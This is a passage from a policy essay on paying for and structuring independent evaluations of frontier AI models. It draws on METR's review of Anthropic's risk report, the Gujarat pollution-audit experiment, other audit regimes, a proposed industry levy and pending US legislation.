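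Because of these problems, a score of 1.9 does not show that Anthropic is below its threshold, and 2.1 does not show that it is above. But outside measurement is still useful. METR did not need a precise estimate to see that the February report's evidence was inadequate, or that the public August report was more confident than the private one. Imprecise tests can also rule out some claims. If METR is right that the speed-up is probably between 1.3 and 3, it is unlikely that AI has made no difference to Anthropic's progress, or that its models are improving 12 times as fast.

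### What a policy supplies that a test cannot

A test can measure what a model does, but someone still has to decide how much danger is acceptable. A policy sets that level before the results arrive, when there is less pressure to choose one that allows a release. METR's estimate, "about twice as fast", drew so much attention partly because Anthropic had already written that a doubling would matter. Without that statement, the estimate would have been interesting but would have had no obvious consequence.

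A policy also specifies who must make a decision and when they must explain it. These requirements can reveal problems that outside testers miss. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons that it had not noticed for 11 months, and it retroactively changed its assessment of the risk. The policy required Anthropic to publish a report, though not necessarily to be so candid. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he was sceptical of these reports at first but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed alarming information that it could have kept to itself.

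The same policy did less to bring about outside measurement. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but, according to Mowshowitz, had not. METR seems to have investigated because Anthropic chose to invite it. A less willing company with an identical policy could have published the same sentence about "a factor of 2" without anyone outside knowing about the less certain version.

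Anthropic's next risk report is due by mid-February 2027. If the report is heavily redacted, it must get outside review only if it covers a model past the automated-research threshold. Anthropic has said it met the threshold because of models it expects to build, and that Mythos 5.2 probably has not met it. If the company decides that no model in the report is past the threshold, it could again redact the evidence without having to show it to anyone outside.

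## Ways to pay for independent evaluation

METR could check Anthropic's claims in 2026 only because Anthropic gave it access and donors paid its staff. Either could stop at any time. Other arrangements would change who pays, who chooses the evaluator and who can stop the funding.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Who can stop the money | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
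| Developer hires an evaluator | Developer | Developer | Developer | Accenture at Anthropic |
| Donors pay | Donors | Donors choose whom to fund; the developer chooses whom to admit | Donors | METR |
| State tests with its own staff | Taxpayers | Government | Government or legislature | AISI, CAISI |
| State pays private evaluators | Taxpayers | A government agency | The agency | METR's contract with the EU's AI Office |
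| Common fund assigns evaluators | Developers | The fund | Contributors if the fund is voluntary; the legislature if it is compulsory | None yet for tests of particular models |
| Insurers require tests | Developer | Insurer, or developer from the insurer's list | Developer, by giving up its cover | None known |

Hiring an evaluator directly is quick and costs taxpayers nothing, but Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor with an unfavourable report has to wonder whether its business will dry up. Donor funding removes that worry, but Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, call philanthropic money unpredictable and too small to support a growing field. METR has $71 million in commitments, which makes "too small" harder to defend in its case, but few other evaluators have comparable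 funding.

Government testers need neither fees nor donations, but politicians can cut their budgets or stop them from publishing, as the White House did with CAISI. CAISI has only about $15 million this year, including part of a loan. A government that pays private evaluators can use people who would never join the civil service, but its officials can pick a contractor who is unlikely to embarrass them.

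None of these arrangements gives an evaluator access to an unreleased model. That takes the developer's consent or a law.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing who pays comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

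From 1996, Gujarat required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by an auditor they hired and paid. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could ban those who filed inaccurate reports, and a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors probably skipped some measurements.

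The experiment covered all 473 factories in two industrial regions that appeared to need this kind of audit. A random draw put 233 of them in a treatment group, and the other 240 carried on as before. The treatment changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, set at 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
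- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Near the end, the engineers also took repeat readings at a sample of the untreated factories. Auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings there as within the legal limit. The pattern was clearest for particles in smoke, where auditors placed 73% of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the engineers found only 19% in that range. The engineers found 59% of these readings over the limit, compared with 7% in the auditors' reports.

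The treatment cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once and reported higher pollution at the factories under the new rules than at the others, so the change cannot be due to better auditors joining the scheme.

Factories in the treatment group also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below untreated factories about six months after the last audits. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator imposed its harshest penalties less than 10% of the time when a factory was just over the limit, but more than 70% of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because a few extremely dirty untreated factories account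 for part of it. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300. They cannot say how much each of the four changes contributed, because they introduced them together. Reported pollution in the treatment group jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped, but they had not randomised its timing.

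The regulator adopted part of the package. Its 2015 guidelines require random assignment, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* adds that auditors now get a fee set in advance.

Licences alone may not make AI evaluators honest. Gujarat's old system certified auditors, rotated them and threatened them with a ban, but they still misreported more than a quarter of readings.

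It is much less clear that the remedy would work for AI. In the first year, 42 audit firms served the factories in the experiment. There are perhaps five leading AI developers, and only a handful of organisations could test whether a model can automate AI research. If four qualify and conflicts of interest rule out two, random assignment would choose between the remaining two, and both would know that they will deal with the same developer again, probably within a year or two. They may also want its staff, free tokens or early access to its next model, none of which a central pool controls.

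Repeat measurements would be harder too. The engineers in Gujarat used the same standard methods as the auditors, so a large gap between their readings was strong evidence of a false report. Two AI evaluators can honestly get different scores because one was better at elicitation. Paying them to agree might lead them to copy each other's methods, including the weak ones. At the prices in the worked example, repeating a fifth of all evaluations would also add an average of $80,000 to the cost of each evaluation with short attempts and $460,000 to the cost of each one with long attempts.

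Finally, the factories that cut their pollution faced a regulator that could penalize them. Honest reports on AI models might change developers' behavior much less, because no government has published a rule on how it will respond to a bad result.

### Credit ratings, company audit and boiler inspection

Companies that issue bonds often pay the agencies that rate them. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 paper by Strobl and Xia, who compared one such agency with another that investors paid. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by issuers probably had more business at stake. One would expect this if fees influence ratings, but the evidence is weaker than that from Gujarat because nobody assigned the agencies at random.

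In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement under which rating agencies would charge issuers upfront, so that issuers would be less able to withhold the fee after seeing a bad rating. AI evaluators could easily do the same. But the issuer still chooses the agency, so an agency that wants the next contract still has a reason to give a favorable rating.

Credit ratings are easier to test against outcomes than AI evaluations are. Borrowers repay or default, so an agency that rates thousands of bonds builds up a record that anyone can check. An AI evaluator that judges the risk of a catastrophe to be very low might be badly wrong for years without anyone finding out. Having few evaluators does not seem to help either. In theory, an evaluator in a concentrated market has more reputation to lose, but Duflo and colleagues conclude from recent American experience that this is not enough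 without regulatory oversight.

Corporate auditing went through a similar crisis. Koivula and Tlaie recount that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted what else auditors can sell to their clients and created a nonprofit overseer that decides who may audit public companies and investigates and fines auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, also wanted companies to be required to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it, and companies still hire and pay their own auditors.

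Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with government approval of its standards and the power to revoke accreditation. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay. An overseer would be useful, but it would have fewer detailed rules to enforce than its counterpart in accounting, where such rules define a correct set of accounts. Its main penalty would also be hard to use, because banning one of three qualified evaluators could leave a developer with nobody to test its models. Compulsory rotation could cause the same shortage.

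Germany's TÜV inspection bodies began after a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, killing one person. More than 20 business owners then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. TÜV organisations now certify products ranging from cars to medical devices. Koivula and Tlaie admire this model because the owners set up a trusted inspector together, and an inspector with many members does not depend on any one of them. Combining inspection with insurance also helped, since an association that pays for explosion damage has a financial reason to find faults.

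Boilers were much better suited to insurance than frontier models are, because there were many of them, they failed one at a time, and a qualified technician could recognise the fault. A failure of a widely used AI model could affect many countries at once. If an insurer sold $1 billion of cover and an accident caused $100 billion of damage, the insurer would bear 1% of the loss and would have far too little reason to pay for careful tests. Koivula and Tlaie accept that the risks are hard to insure, and want laws that make developers clearly liable for harm. Insurers may also not want to cover AI risks. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude these risks from their policies, since insurers have no reason to test for risks they don't cover.

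### A common fund and a levy

Koivula and Tlaie propose that the leading developers pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and provide the initial money, perhaps by expanding its AI Safety Fund. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, partly because competitors who pool money can face antitrust problems. The fund would set minimum qualifications, approve methods and move evaluators between companies after a set period. It would also give evaluators a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

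As in the Gujarat experiment, the company being tested doesn't pay its evaluator directly under this plan. The plan doesn't assign evaluators randomly or repeat tests systematically, though the fund could do both where there are enough evaluators.

Each company could contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In July 2025, Koivula and Tlaie calculated that this would be $10 million to $50 million per company, similar to what large American companies pay for a financial audit. Capital spending has since grown so much that a lower rate would also raise a useful amount. The table applies two rates to the roughly $740 billion that four companies planned to spend in 2026.

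| Company | Planned capital spending | Levy at 0.01% | Levy at 0.05% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $220 billion | $22 million | $110 million |
| Alphabet | $205 billion | $20.5 million | $102.5 million |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $17 million | $85 million |
| Meta | $145 billion | $14.5 million | $72.5 million |
| Total | $740 billion | $74 million | $370 million |

At 0.01%, the fund would have almost as much each year as AISI. Suppose it spent 10% on administration and repeated a fifth of its evaluations. At the worked example's prices, it could pay for about 20 first-time evaluations with long attempts:

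$66.6 million ÷ ($2.78 million + 0.2 × $2.3 million) ≈ 20.6

If each model needed separate evaluations for hacking, biology and automated research, the fund could cover about seven models a year.

But capital spending is a poor base for the levy. It includes Amazon's warehouses but leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent much of their computing power from other companies. Amazon would pay $22 million, and Anthropic would pay nothing. The levy would also shrink if the building boom ended, even though the models would still need testing.

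Developers' spending on computing would be a fairer base for a levy, but a smaller one. Anthropic was spending about $17.9 billion a year on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At a rate of 0.01%, it would owe $1.8 million a year, less than the cost of one evaluation with long attempts. Collecting a fifth of the $74 million from Anthropic would require a rate of about 0.08%. A levy on both bases would charge twice for the same chips, once when Amazon bought them and again when Anthropic rented them.

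The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, contains a definition of AI spending that might work better. It counts everything a company spends on developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, whether or not the company records it as capital spending. That would include rented computing for training and leave out warehouses. A tax based on this definition would also apply to safety work, but at a rate of around 0.1% this would hardly matter.

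A voluntary fund would have free riders, because a company that stayed out would still benefit from public trust in the industry and from any tests the fund published. Large contributors would also keep some of the influence that the fund was meant to remove. If Amazon left after a harsh report, for example, the fund would lose 30% of its income. Voluntary contributions may also stay small, as the AI Safety Fund started with a little over $10 million in total. A compulsory levy would fix most of these problems, at least for companies within reach of the law.

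A percentage levy would favour smaller developers. A developer that spent $500 million a year would owe $50,000 at 0.01%, but even the cheaper evaluation costs $880,000, so larger companies would cover most of its testing. This subsidy is reasonable because the cost of a proper test depends on what the model can do, not on the size of the company that trained it, though the larger companies might object to subsidising a competitor.

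A compulsory levy on AI developers, with an independent body choosing the evaluators, looks better than having developers hire evaluators directly. But making the levy the only source of money would be unwise. Government institutes with their own budgets and evaluators funded by donors could still publish findings that the levy's managers would rather not pay for.

### Laws and bills

None of the American laws and bills in the table below sets up such a fund. Most rely on private auditors or on independent verification organisations, which are evaluators that a government has licensed or officially recognised.

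| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 813 | Signed in September 2026; voluntary | The company | The company may pay market rates, but not by result |
| California AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026; registry due by January 2029 | The company, from registered auditors | Sets no audit fee; auditors pay to register |
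| FRONTIER Act | In committee since July 2026; under revision | The developer; the largest must use a licensed organisation | The developer may pay its compliance auditor, but not by result |
| Great American AI Act | Draft, not introduced as of July 2026 | The developer must have a licensed auditor | Unclear |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Leaked in October 2026; under revision | Unclear; evaluators need no licence | Unclear |

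SB 813 gives a California agency until January 2028 to develop criteria for recognising verification organisations. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), these organisations must be free from the assessed company's control and must report funding changes that affect their independence, but no developer has to use one. The law takes effect in January, according to Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

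Developers may still feel pressure to get audits. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, a court can treat an audit under the state's standards as relevant, though not conclusive. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, complained that this could turn a voluntary audit into an expected one. That is a fair reading of the law, and supporters of outside testing may consider this effect the best part of it. OpenAI belongs to the association but endorsed the bill two weeks later, on the day Governor Gavin Newsom signed it.

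AB 1405 is stricter about personal conflicts. From January 2029, only registered auditors may carry out the AI audits it covers, and they may not seek or negotiate a job with a company while auditing it, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). If METR's assessment of Anthropic had been such an audit, this rule would have excluded the evaluator who was in job talks with the company. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months afterwards, but the final law does not include that ban.

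Illinois, by contrast, will make audits compulsory from 2028, but it leaves the largest developers to commission their own.

The FRONTIER Act would do the most to require outside checks. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July, and the House sent it to two committees, as LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two levels:

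- Large developers, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety policies. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other.
- Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation. It would judge whether their safety measures were adequate, including for models they use only internally, and report at least every six months.

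As introduced, the bill would also charge large developers a fee to cover only the cost of a government register. Congress could extend that fee to pay for evaluations.

The licensing scheme resembles the system that failed in Gujarat, because the developer would choose its own verifier from a licensed list, but it has stronger protections. The verifier would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before officials saw it. The government could also revoke the licence of a verifier whose approved models turned out to be unsafe, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This penalty depends on someone discovering the failure, which in Gujarat took repeat measurements.

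Developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the government first licensed one that could take on a client. The delay is sensible because there are so few evaluators, but a slow licensing office could postpone the requirement indefinitely.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan has been rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. The new version would override only state laws weaker than it and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which improves her chances. The current bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so she would have to reintroduce it.

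The licensing idea also appears in the Great American AI Act, an earlier and broader draft by the same two sponsors. The draft would move CAISI out of NIST and have it license verification organisations. Transformer reported in July that frontier developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. By then, a clause overriding state laws had left the draft with almost no chance of passing in that Congress, and its sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately.

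Anthropic's draft AI safety bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would not require evaluators to have a licence. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the part on state laws, according to TNW's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Not requiring licences would let new evaluators start sooner, which matters when there are so few. But if developers also chose their own evaluators, they could hire unqualified ones. The draft also seems inconsistent with Anthropic's stated preference for pooled or government funding, unless the company intends to pursue that separately.

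### Objections

The largest developers can easily afford the cost, since $74 million is one ten-thousandth of the planned capital spending. It could burden a company that only just counts as large under the FRONTIER Act. Such a company might have revenue of about $17 million a year, and the cheaper evaluation in the worked example would cost 5% of that. A compliance audit should cost less. A common fund could also pay for smaller companies' tests.

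Secrecy is a more serious problem, because if a fund moved evaluators between developers, each evaluator would learn several competitors' secrets. The FRONTIER Act would let developers keep documents on their premises and restrict note-taking during compliance audits. A developer that redacted a report it had to publish would have to explain why and send the government an unredacted copy. Under a rule like that, officials would have seen the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment.

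Any body that hands out money or licences can also be influenced by the people it is supposed to check. Fathom, the policy nonprofit that helped draft the FRONTIER Act, argues for several competing verifiers and a government that can revoke their licences. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who depended on developers for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff". Competition could make that danger worse if developers choose their verifiers, because the most lenient verifier would attract the most clients. Government control has its own risks, as CAISI's experience shows. California's law requires engineers from AI companies to join the groups that advise on standards. Their knowledge will be useful, but the state will need enough experts of its own to notice when their advice is self-serving.

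The last objection is that compulsory audits would occupy the people needed to invent better tests. The Business Software Alliance makes the related point that methods are still changing, so official recognition could favour the wrong ones too early. Embedding teams at all the leading developers would already occupy most of METR's staff, and compulsory audits would have some of them checking whether reports were on time. SB 813 directs the state to accept audits prepared for similar rules where practicable, which should reduce duplicated work. A fund could also reserve some of its money for research; a fifth of $74 million would provide $14.8 million a year.
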